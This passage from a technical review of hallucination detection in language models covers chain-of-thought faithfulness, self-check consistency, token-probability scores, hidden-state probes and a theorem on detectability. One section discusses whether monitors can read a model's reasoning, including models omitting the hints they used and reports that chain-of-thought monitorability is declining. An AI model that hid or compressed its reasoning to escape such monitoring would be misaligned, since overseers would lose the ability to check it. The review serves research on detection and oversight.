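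They also sampled many chains for the same question and computed the chance that at least one of $k$ mentions the hint. For one model, Google's gemma-3-4b-it, and the professor hint, this reached nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$. The other two models stayed below 0.5, and for hints in the form of tags or visual marks the extra samples hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that models compress their reasons. It's a lenient standard, though. If every sample independently had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the result would be

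$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89,$$

and a user who reads one sample would still miss the hint seven times in eight.

The other reply concerns tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. In most hint experiments, the model can understand the hint at once, so it doesn't need to write about it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested hints that take work to decipher. METR gave three models mathematics problems that they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. One clue gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The researchers estimated how often a model could solve each clue without any reasoning and looked separately at the clues where that rate was near zero.

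In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out. The result depends on accepting either one as sufficient. When METR required an explicit mention of the clue, the models did not reliably provide it, even on hard clues. METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning without seeing the clue and decide whether the solver had used one. It correctly identified 99.3 percent of the runs with a clue and 96.2 percent of those without. METR concedes that the special prompt it used to push the models to use the clues may have made them mention the clues more often.

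How much this helps a hallucination detector depends on whether the check needs written reasoning. The single-pass check caught many more false sentences with reasoning, so the writing appeared to contribute to the verdict for some of them. Reasoning added almost nothing in SelfCheckGPT-Prompt, and METR's result gives little reason to trust a chain of thought there. But accuracy gains are an imperfect guide to whether a verdict depends on the reasoning. In the experiments by Lanham and colleagues, reasoning barely improved accuracy on LogiQA, yet answers depended on it more there than on any other dataset except AQuA.

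The range of tasks that need written reasoning may also be shrinking. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that chain-of-thought monitorability was substantially lower in its GPT-6 Astra model than in previous models, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from the reasoning what a model is doing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve what models can do without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what the chain contains. The researchers call measures of these two abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect monitorability to decline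 as models become more capable.

### How often the verdict changes

Studies of verdict consistency come closer to hallucination detection, because some of them test fact-checking. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) used 84 false health claims that cite a real study and misrepresent it. A model received each claim with either the full study or selected passages, then wrote an explanation and a verdict of correct, incorrect or not enough information. The researchers ran each case three times with very little randomness, and tried both a short and a detailed prompt.

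| Model and evidence | Verdict "incorrect", short prompt | Verdict "incorrect", detailed prompt | Same verdict in all three runs, short prompt | Same verdict in all three runs, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, full study | 32.5% | 74.6% | 71.4% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5, selected passages | 42.5% | 69.0% | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, full study | 39.7% | 73.4% | 81.0% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, selected passages | 31.7% | 77.0% | 79.8% | 86.9% |

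When given the full study, GPT-5 failed to repeat its verdict on more than a quarter of the claims, whichever prompt it received. When given selected passages and the detailed prompt, it failed to do so on only about 5 percent. Long evidence may leave more room for different readings, but Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, showed hardly any difference between the full study and selected passages.

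Changing the prompt had a much larger effect than rerunning it. For GPT-5 with the full study, most of the change came from claims it had previously labelled "not enough information". The share of these verdicts fell from 46.8 to 9.5 percent, while the share of false claims it called correct fell only from 20.6 to 15.9 percent. The detailed prompt seems mainly to have lowered the threshold for giving a definite verdict. As in the labelling experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, some of the apparent instability is probably a change of criterion.

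When given the full study and the detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 repeated its verdict on every claim across all three runs, but it called only 44.6 percent of the claims incorrect, although all of them were false. High scores on this test need caution, because a model that always answered "incorrect" would score 100 percent. GPT-5 called 84.9 percent of the claims incorrect without any study to read, more than when it was given the evidence. Ghafoor and colleagues point out that the published fact-checks may have been in its training data.

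They also compared the explanations with those of expert reviewers. Only 19 percent of GPT-5's separate lines of reasoning matched an expert's, but about 82 percent either matched or were judged sound without matching. For Claude Opus 4.7 this combined share was 87 percent, the highest of the three models, even though it reached the right verdict least often. These ratings measure whether a reason is good, not whether it produced the verdict. Language models did part of the rating, and a single author did the manual checks.

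In other measurements, verdicts ranged from completely stable to frequently changing. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for hallucinations by AI agents, reran its judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, twice with randomness switched on. The reruns agreed with the baseline on 85 and 82 percent of verdicts. The paper describes the judge as largely stable, though about one verdict in six differed. In *CLEV* (2025), a GPT judge marked 100 answers to general-knowledge questions as true or false five times over. It never changed a verdict, but its explanations often cited different facts for the same judgement. A user who reruns such a check and gets the same verdict with a different justification can't assume that any one of the cited facts was essential.

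Small models can give consistent verdicts across reruns and still be sensitive to the wording of the prompt. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) ran its judges five times without randomness on answers to TruthfulQA and found their verdicts consistent. But a judge based on Mistral 7B changed 18 percent of its verdicts under one of three prompt variations. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that prompt variation severely affected many models on factuality benchmarks, including FEVER, a well-known set of claims. That study scored answers by the probability the model assigned to each option, so written reasoning did not contribute to the instability.

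The evidence on answer order comes mostly from exam questions. In Young's experiment, moving a wrong option to the first position led to a switch to that option in only 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3 percent. Turpin and colleagues found much larger effects in 2023, with older models and a position pattern that ran through the prompt. Among hallucination detectors, *HalluScan* (2026) has its judge assess the claims in an answer in random order to guard against position bias, but it doesn't report how many verdicts would change without this step.

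A check can also contradict itself, for instance by listing a date as false and then passing the answer. A program that reads only the last word of the check would record the pass and miss the contradiction. There appear to be no direct measurements of how often hallucination checks contradict themselves. The triangle with two different side lengths shows that a final answer can be inconsistent with the steps before it, but that example comes from mathematics.

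### Correcting an answer without outside information

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their own answers on reasoning tasks without external feedback, and sometimes performed worse after trying. This bears on whether a model that can judge its own answers can also repair them.

A little arithmetic shows how a review can do harm. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $r$ the share of right answers that the review spoils and $w$ the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Accuracy afterwards is

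$$p(1 - r) + (1 - p)w,$$

so the review helps only if $(1 - p)w > pr$. If 80 answers in 100 are right, and the model spoils 10 percent of those and repairs 30 percent of the rest, it loses 8 and gains 6. The better a model is to begin with, the fewer errors it has left to repair, and the more each false alarm costs. A detector that only flags answers avoids this loss, because the user can still keep a right answer that it flags by mistake.

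Chain-of-Verification improved biographies without looking anything up, which seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, but the tasks differ. A biography contains many separate facts that a model can check one at a time or delete, while deleting the only answer to a mathematics problem doesn't help someone who needs it. Both results come from 2023 models, and stronger models may fix and introduce errors at different rates.

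Studies of self-correction also differ in the feedback the model uses. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) distinguishes feedback that the model produces itself from external feedback, which can come from a program that runs the code, a search engine or a stronger model, for example. Some methods even use the known correct answer as feedback. Their success has little bearing on a deployed assistant, because a user who had the correct answer would not need the check.

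## Reading a hallucination signal from inside the model

Parameter-based methods look for signs of hallucination in the model's computation instead of its written reasoning. Each internal score is based on an assumption about what happens inside a model when it hallucinates, and fails where that assumption is wrong. Probes and fine-tuned detectors don't require such an assumption, but they have to be trained on labelled examples.

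### Token probability and entropy

Suppose a model has written "The Suez Canal opened to ships in" and must produce the year next. For simplicity, assume each year is one token. The model gives 1869 a probability of 0.5, 1896 a probability of 0.4 and a third year the remaining 0.1.

Perplexity measures how improbable the chosen tokens were. For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$, it is

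$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right).$$

For a single token this is one divided by the probability, so 1869 would score 2 and 1896 would score 2.5. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over all the possible tokens $v$:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\log p(v \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

In the example, the entropy is 0.94 whichever year the model picks. If the model had put a probability of 0.98 on one year and 0.01 on each of the other two, the entropy would be 0.11.

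Both scores rely on the model being unsure when it hallucinates, and on doubt about a fact appearing as doubt about the next token. But a model can be confidently wrong. If training has led it to assign a probability of 0.95 to the false date 1896, that date has a perplexity of only 1.05. A model can also be unsure how to word a fact it has no doubt about.

Uncertainty over wording affects perplexity more in long answers. If a 30-token answer contains a false year with a probability of 0.4 and every other token has 0.95, its perplexity is 1.08. A true answer of the same length, with five tokens at 0.5 because several phrasings would do and the rest at 0.95, has a perplexity of 1.17 and looks more suspicious. Averaging over all the tokens dilutes the signal from the false year. *CLAWS*, a 2025 paper on telling creative solutions from hallucinated ones, describes the same problem when a detector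 averages entropy over a whole response.

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, tested both scores on long answers. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 200 prompts from LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed factual answers. They split the answers into single claims and checked each with Google Search. Then they averaged the probabilities or entropies over all of a claim's tokens, over only the least certain ones, and over only those in names and other entities. No version was reliably better than guessing at separating true claims from false ones. The researchers attribute this to the scores measuring confidence in one phrasing of a claim rather than in the claim itself.

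This is a failure only of output probability and entropy, which the paper calls the model's "internal states". A probe on hidden states did much better in the same study.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, got better results from the same two scores, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.76 on LongFact answers from two other Llama models. They scored each name, date or citation where it appeared in the answer, using its least certain token, whereas Qin and colleagues scored claims that a model had extracted. That may explain part of the difference, but not all of it, since Qin and colleagues also tried the least certain tokens. On short trivia answers, where wording adds little uncertainty, perplexity and entropy reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.94.

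### Spread across answers and across tokens

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, proposed a score called EigenScore that compares several answers through their hidden states:

1. Ask the model the same question $K$ times with randomness switched on. The researchers used $K = 10$.
2. For each answer, take the hidden state of its last token at a middle layer. This list of numbers serves as a summary of the whole answer.
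3. Compute the $K \times K$ covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how similar each pair of summaries is.
4. Compute the score from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $\Sigma + \alpha I$, which measure how much the summaries vary in independent directions:

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i.$$

The constant $\alpha$, set to 0.001, keeps the logarithm finite when two summaries are identical.

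If the summaries of two answers each have variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$, the eigenvalues are $1 + \rho + \alpha$ and $1 - \rho + \alpha$. The score is −1.91 when the answers nearly agree ($\rho = 0.99$) and −0.02 when they have little in common ($\rho = 0.2$), so a higher score means more disagreement. If the summaries follow a Gaussian distribution, the score also measures their entropy.

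Like SelfCheckGPT, EigenScore relies on the assumption that a model's answers to the same question vary more when they are hallucinated. Its advantage is that it compares hidden states, which should be similar for "1869" and "in the year 1869" even though the words differ. On three older open models, it beat perplexity and a measure of word overlap on three of four question-answering datasets, leading word overlap by up to 8.9 AUROC points. Perplexity did best on the fourth, TriviaQA, where most answers were only one or two words long.

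A model that gives the same false answer every time gets a low EigenScore. Chen and colleagues suspected that extreme values in the next-to-last layer make a model overconfident, so they tried to reduce such cases by clipping the highest and lowest 0.2 percent.

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, point out that EigenScore assesses a set of answers rather than any one of them. If a model gives 1869 seven times and 1896 three times, the score is the same for a user who received the right date and a user who received the wrong one. Sriramanan and colleagues also criticise the *INSIDE* study for labelling answers by their word overlap with the reference, which may barely change when an answer contains several hallucinated words.

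LLM-Check needs only one answer. It runs the prompt and the answer through the model together and collects the hidden states of all $m$ tokens at one layer into a matrix $H$, with singular values $\sigma_i$. The Hidden Score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\log\det(H^\top H) = \frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sigma_i.$$

This calculation is nearly the same as EigenScore, but it uses the tokens of one text instead of several answers. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) interprets the result as the logarithm of the volume that the tokens' hidden states span. This volume tends to be larger for hallucinations, which means their representations are more diffuse.

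The attention score applies the same idea to attention. Each layer has several attention heads, units that work in parallel and each compute their own map of how much every token draws on the others. Because a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, the map is triangular, and its determinant is simply the product of the diagonal entries $a_{jj}$, the attention that each token gives to itself. The score for one head is

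$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log a_{jj}.$$

Sriramanan and colleagues assume that a model's training data usually included the fact, so the model processes a false version differently, even when it wrote that version itself. They note in support that a model that hallucinates an answer will often give the correct one when sampled again. *D-Score* (2026) suggests more specifically that the hidden states may encode both the false statement and some counter-evidence, and so spread over more directions. Its score counts the directions whose singular values are close to the largest.

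It isn't clear in advance whether hallucination should raise or lower an internal score. According to *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, hallucinations are associated with higher attention scores, whereas *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) treats weak self-attention as a possible sign of hallucination. Both could be right about their own data, but a user can't interpret a high score without knowing which relationship applies.

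The formula for these scores needs no training, but using them to detect hallucinations still takes some labelled data. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* follows the LLM-Check procedure and picks the best layer and threshold on a validation set with equal numbers of hallucinated and correct answers.

LLM-Check is up to 450 times faster than some of the methods its developers compared it with, because it doesn't require generating extra answers. It can check text from a closed commercial model by running the text through an open one, but the score then measures how the open model processes the claim, so it depends on the open model's knowledge.

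The attention score is only moderately accurate. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on Llama-3.2-3B and reports AUROCs of 0.743 on school mathematics and 0.637 on reading comprehension. SinkProbe, the paper's own method, scored 0.845 and 0.769.

### From labels to a threshold

A probe learns from examples which patterns in the hidden states go with hallucination. The usual procedure has four steps:

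1. Collect answers and label each one as correct or hallucinated.
2. Run each answer through the model and save the hidden state $h$ of a chosen token at a chosen layer.
3. Fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

is close to 1 for hallucinations and close to 0 for correct answers. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

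4. Choose a threshold on separate labelled answers, and flag new answers that score above it.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and 1, and training had produced weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The weighted sum plus the constant is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is 0.82, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the answer. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation still takes far less computation than running the language model, whose own weights stay the same.

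This is a linear probe. Some probes use a small neural network instead of one weighted sum. An early example is SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). According to Sriramanan and colleagues, its network learned from the hidden states of short, simple sentences labeled true or false, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion." The answers of a present-day assistant are long and far more complex.

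A later paper, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), tests how much the network adds by training both kinds of probe at every layer. (A quantized model stores its weights at lower precision to save memory.) It finds that a linear probe on the middle layers can pick up the signal. The paper summarises each model by the AUROC of its best layer, which is optimistic unless the best layer is chosen using separate data.

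Labeling answers as true or false is the expensive part of training a probe. Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2024, don't need those labels. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, and the probe learns to predict it from hidden states, so a user doesn't have to generate the samples. According to Obeso and colleagues, these probes are slightly less accurate than the sampling method. Because they are trained to predict disagreement rather than falsehood, they probably miss errors that a model repeats every time, as other consistency methods do.

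### Flagging names and dates in long answers

A single label for a long answer is not very useful when the answer mixes true and false statements. Obeso and colleagues therefore trained probes to score every token as the model writes it. They focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text.

To get training data, the researchers extended LongFact to about ten times its size, adding prompts about specialised topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. The models they studied then answered the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4, with access to web search, marked the entities in each answer and labelled them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations. For their two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, they trained on about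 25,000 answers, including some short ones.

The labels contain errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84 percent. In a test with planted errors, the labelling procedure caught 729 of 904 and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the true entities.

The training also has to turn entity labels into token labels. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, so a probe trained to give every token a high score would learn to flag correct tokens too. The training therefore shifts gradually from evaluating the probe on every token to evaluating it only on the highest-scoring token in each entity. A false entity then needs only one token with a high score, while a true entity needs low scores on all its tokens. When the probe is used, an entity's score is also the highest score among its tokens.

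The researchers trained a linear probe and a version with adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to the language model's layers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Method | LongFact (long factual answers) | HealthBench (medical answers) | TriviaQA (short answers) | MATH (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
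| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes were trained on nothing from HealthBench or MATH, so their results there show that they transferred to new subjects and even to problems without entities. Their advantage over the simple scores was largest on long answers. On TriviaQA with the smaller Llama model, entropy (0.94) scored slightly higher than the linear probe (0.92). That dataset left out any question that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so ordinary short questions are probably harder for all the methods.

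Linear probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower on short answers than probes trained on short ones. Probes with adapters also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUROC on the model's own text.

In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear probe with a small network and report that the AUROC on LongFact rose from 0.90 to 0.95 for Qwen2.5-7B. This result needs caution because, for each probe, the paper's AUROC and accuracy values match to four decimal places, although the two measure different things.

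Probes with high AUROCs still make many errors. At a threshold that flags 10 percent of the true entities in LongFact answers, the adapter probe for the 70B model catches 72 percent of the false ones. In an answer with 45 true entities and 5 false ones, it would flag about 4.5 true entities and 3.6 false ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

Obeso and colleagues also had the model stop and decline to answer whenever a token scored above 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, this reduced the share of questions Llama-3.3-70B attempted from 76.1 to 19.1 percent and raised the share of its attempts that were right from 27.9 to 50.4 percent. Out of every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, but right answers also fell, from about 21 to 10. The researchers consider this loss too large for practical use.

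Adapters can also damage the model they are meant to monitor. When trained without a constraint, they lowered the smaller Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 70.9 to 63.4 percent. A training penalty for changing the model's output probabilities prevented this damage and left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.89. A linear probe can't cause this damage because it doesn't change the language model.

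The focus on entities also limits what the probes can detect. The phrase "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" names a real institution and a real year, and can still be false about the person it describes. The labelling procedure sometimes marks the whole phrase in such cases, but the probes do not specifically target false relationships between entities.

### Estimating the risk before the answer

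Some probes use only the question, so they can predict, before the model writes anything, that it is likely to hallucinate. The system can then search for information or pass the question to a stronger model.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, argue that a yes-or-no label is the wrong training target for such a probe, because a model can give both right and wrong answers to the same question. They sample ten answers to each question and train the probe to predict the share that are wrong. If three of ten answers about the Suez Canal give a false date, the target is 0.3. A label based only on the model's most likely answer could be 0, the same as for a question the model always answers correctly.

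The probe also has to decide which tokens of the question matter. Where a simple probe averages the hidden states $h_j$ of all the tokens, this one learns a list of numbers $q$ and uses it to weight them:

$$\hat{h} = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q^\top h_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q^\top h_k)}.$$

It then applies the usual formula to $\hat{h}$. In tests with five small open models, this weighting often helped more than the new target did. For Qwen3.5-9B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the AUROC was 0.70 for the simple average, 0.85 with learned weights and 0.86 with both changes.

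Across models and datasets, the full method scored between 0.59 and 0.86. Its weakest results were on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. For Qwen2.5-7B on that dataset, the probe did no better than a rule based on question length, which scored 0.60. Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained a separate probe for every model and dataset, so these figures don't show how well a probe would handle unfamiliar questions.

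A probe of this kind can't replace a check of the finished answer. It runs before the model writes the date, so its score is the same whether the model then writes 1869 or 1896.

### Asking the model, and training it to reply

Obeso and colleagues also quoted a sentence from the model's finished answer back to it and asked whether the sentence contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on short trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long ones.

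These figures do not measure written self-checks, because the prompt told the model to reply "Yes" or "No" and it wrote no reasoning. They also are not directly comparable with the table above, because this test scored whole sentences rather than entities and used only sentences in which all the marked entities had the same label. But the researchers ran their adapter probe on the same sentences, and they conclude that internal signals work better for long answers.

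Qin and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because they tested a probe and replies with and without reasoning on the same claims. They used 2,711 claims from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to LongFact prompts, with labels based on web searches, and repeated the test on biographies. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50 percent.

| Method | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
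| Model states a probability | 53.4% | 56.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT, 20 samples | 69.1% | 71.9% |
| Model replies "True" or "False" | 69.9% | 72.3% |
| Model reasons in writing, then replies | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Probe on hidden states | 74.4% | 77.0% |
| Model fine-tuned to reply "True" or "False" | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| RATE-FT (fine-tuning with explanations and questions) | 79.6% | 80.9% |

On LongFact, written reasoning let the model match the probe without any training. On biographies, it closed about half of the gap, and the probe also did better than written reasoning with the three other language models in the study. The evidence favours the probe, but only by a few points, which is much smaller than its lead over a yes-or-no prompt.

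Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a specific task. Qin and colleagues trained adapters to make the model reply correctly about each claim, and used the probability of the word "True" as the score. Ordinary fine-tuning beat the probe by a small margin, 1.2 to 2.4 points, and only a tenth of the claims were in the test set, so the LongFact result alone would not establish the lead. But fine-tuning was ahead on both datasets and with all four language models.

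Obeso and colleagues tried the same kind of fine-tuning and found only a marginal improvement over asking. One important difference is that their model judged sentences within a long conversation, whereas Qin and colleagues presented separate claims, which are easier to assess on their own. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts, or training data with written reasoning, might have worked better.

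Qin and colleagues' method, RATE-FT, adds an explanation to each training label of whether the search results support the claim. It also turns each claim into a question with a correct answer. For a false claim about the canal's opening, the extra example would ask when the canal opened and give 1869 as the answer. Explanations alone raised accuracy on LongFact from 76.1 to 77.5 percent, and adding the questions raised it to 79.6 percent.

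RATE-FT's training examples put the label before the explanation, so the detector can take its score from the first word of the reply without waiting for the rest. Any explanation the model writes afterwards therefore can't have contributed to that score. RATE-FT trains on explanations to improve the verdict, not to show how the model reached it.

### Why labelled falsehoods matter

All of the more accurate detectors described above learned from examples of false statements. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that, in an idealised setting, such examples can make an otherwise unsolvable detection problem solvable.

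The setting has a list of possible worlds $L_1, L_2, \dots$, each a set of the statements true in that world. One of them, $K$, is the real world, but the detector is not told which. The language model is a set $G$ of the statements it can produce, and it hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$. The detector receives the statements of $K$ one at a time, in any order. It can also check whether a given statement belongs to $G$ or to any of the listed worlds. After each step it outputs a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if its verdicts eventually become correct and stay correct, however long that takes.

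A detector given only true examples can succeed exactly when a learner could work out from the same examples which world is real. If a learner can identify the real world, $K$, the detector can compare the model's statements with it. Conversely, a learner can use a successful detector to identify $K$. The learner treats each candidate world as if it were a language model and runs the detector on it. It discards any candidate that lacks a statement it has already seen or that the detector reports as hallucinating. Eventually the first remaining candidate is $K$.

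Identification is impossible for many lists of worlds. For example, suppose all possible statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world $W_n$ only the first $n$ are true, and in $W_\infty$ all of them are. A model that can produce every statement hallucinates in every world except $W_\infty$. An adversary shows the detector statement 1 repeatedly. Since the real world could be $W_1$, the detector must eventually report hallucination. The adversary then adds statement 2, waits for another report of hallucination, adds statement 3, and so on. Every statement eventually appears, so the real world is $W_\infty$ and the model never hallucinates. But the detector reports hallucination infinitely often, so its verdicts never settle on the right answer.

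(Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which each world consists of the multiples of one whole number, and state that no detector exists for it. This appears to be a slip. The greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the right world. The theorem doesn't depend on the example.)

Labelled false statements remove the difficulty for every countable list of worlds. The detector now receives every possible statement with a correct label, and checks whether the model can produce any of the false ones. If the model hallucinates, the detector eventually finds one of its false statements, and if it doesn't, the detector never reports a hallucination.

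Karbasi and colleagues assume that every statement is clearly true or false, that the examples contain no errors, and that time and computing power are unlimited. They also leave out prompts. They argue that these simplifications strengthen the negative result, because a problem that is impossible under easy conditions should be at least as hard in practice. The same simplifications weaken the positive result. Nobody has a complete, error-free list of false statements, and the procedure in the proof only looks statements up, whereas a probe has to recognise falsehoods that aren't on the list.

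The theorem also concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, while a user wants to know whether a particular answer is false. It does not rule out detectors that are right more often than not. Perplexity and EigenScore can score above 0.5 without any false examples in training, because they use signals from inside the model and are not guaranteed to be right in every possible world. The practical experiments support the more modest conclusion that labelled errors help a great deal.

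### A number without a reason

All of these methods produce a score, but a probe's score lacks the direct meaning of perplexity or EigenScore. High perplexity means that the model assigned low probability to its own wording, and a high EigenScore means that its answers varied. A probe's score is a weighted sum of thousands of unlabeled numbers from a hidden state, and it measures how closely that state resembles those of past hallucinations.

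Token-level probes locate the problem. Obeso and colleagues highlight suspicious words in yellow, with a stronger colour for a higher score, so a user would see that "1896" is doubtful while the rest of the sentence is not. The highlighting doesn't give the correct year or indicate why the detector flagged it. Their labelling procedure produced reasons, since Claude had to add a brief note on what its search had found for each entity, but they trained the probe only on the labels.

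## What the internal signal measures

Researchers often describe what a probe detects as a kind of knowledge. Azaria and Mitchell, for instance, titled their paper on SAPLMA *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. On that reading, a model that writes a false date also has some internal record that the date is false, and the probe recovers it.

Experiments can test whether the internal signal is a record of the model's own errors. If it is, a probe should catch errors whatever their cause, and it should keep working when the topic or language changes. It should also work best on the internal states of the model that made the error, since no other model would contain that record.

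### Errors with and without recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject of a question. Recall is somewhat correlated with truth, because a model that has learned nothing about a person has to invent an answer. But a model can recall a real connection and misapply it. For example, training text often mentions Barack Obama together with Chicago, which is the right answer if the question is where he taught law but the wrong one if it is where he was born.

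An associated hallucination is an error that comes from a connection the model has learned between the subject and the wrong answer. An unassociated hallucination involves no such connection, as when a model has no information about a person named Brenda Johnston but gives her birthplace as Portland.

To get examples of both, they had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, complete 12,293 sentences about someone's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They then sorted the wrong answers as follows:

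1. Run the prompt and record the probabilities $P$ that the model gives to each possible next token.
2. Run it again with attention to the person's name blocked, so that later tokens can't draw on the name, and record the new probabilities $Q$.
3. Measure how far the probabilities moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_v Q(v)\log\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}, \qquad M = \frac{P + Q}{2}.$$

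4. Label the error associated if the divergence is above the average for correct answers, and unassociated if it is not.

Suppose only two next tokens are possible. If blocking the name changes their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 0.28, and the answer depended heavily on who the person was. If the probabilities change from 0.30 and 0.70 to 0.25 and 0.75, the divergence is about 0.002, and the name hardly mattered. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

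Cheang and colleagues then traced how the model produced each kind of answer, building on *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which describes correct recall in three stages. Early layers gather information about the subject in the hidden states of its name, attention in the middle layers carries that information to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers extract the answer from it. Cheang and colleagues disrupted each stage at one depth after another and measured the change in the model's output. Disrupting a stage had a similar effect on associated hallucinations and correct answers, but a much weaker effect on unassociated hallucinations.

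This result is built in for the attention stage, because the errors were sorted using blocked attention. The other two stages, presented as an independent check, are only partly independent because information about the name has to pass through attention to affect the answer.

The hidden states at the last token show a similar pattern. By layer 25 of LLaMA, the average cosine similarity between two of these states (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated) was about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations. Without information about a particular person, the states stay close to what the sentence template alone would produce, and they form a cluster that a probe can learn to recognise.

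The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing each kind of LLaMA error from correct answers. The first three signals are inputs to a trained probe, and the last two are single numbers.

| Signal | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
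| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Mistral gave similar results, with AUROCs no higher than 0.63 on associated hallucinations. Comparing five sampled answers from LLaMA did no better than the probes, with AUROCs of 0.84 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 on associated ones.

Page views predict unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the best probe. Much of what a probe detects in these cases is apparently that the subject is obscure, which someone could find out without looking inside the model.

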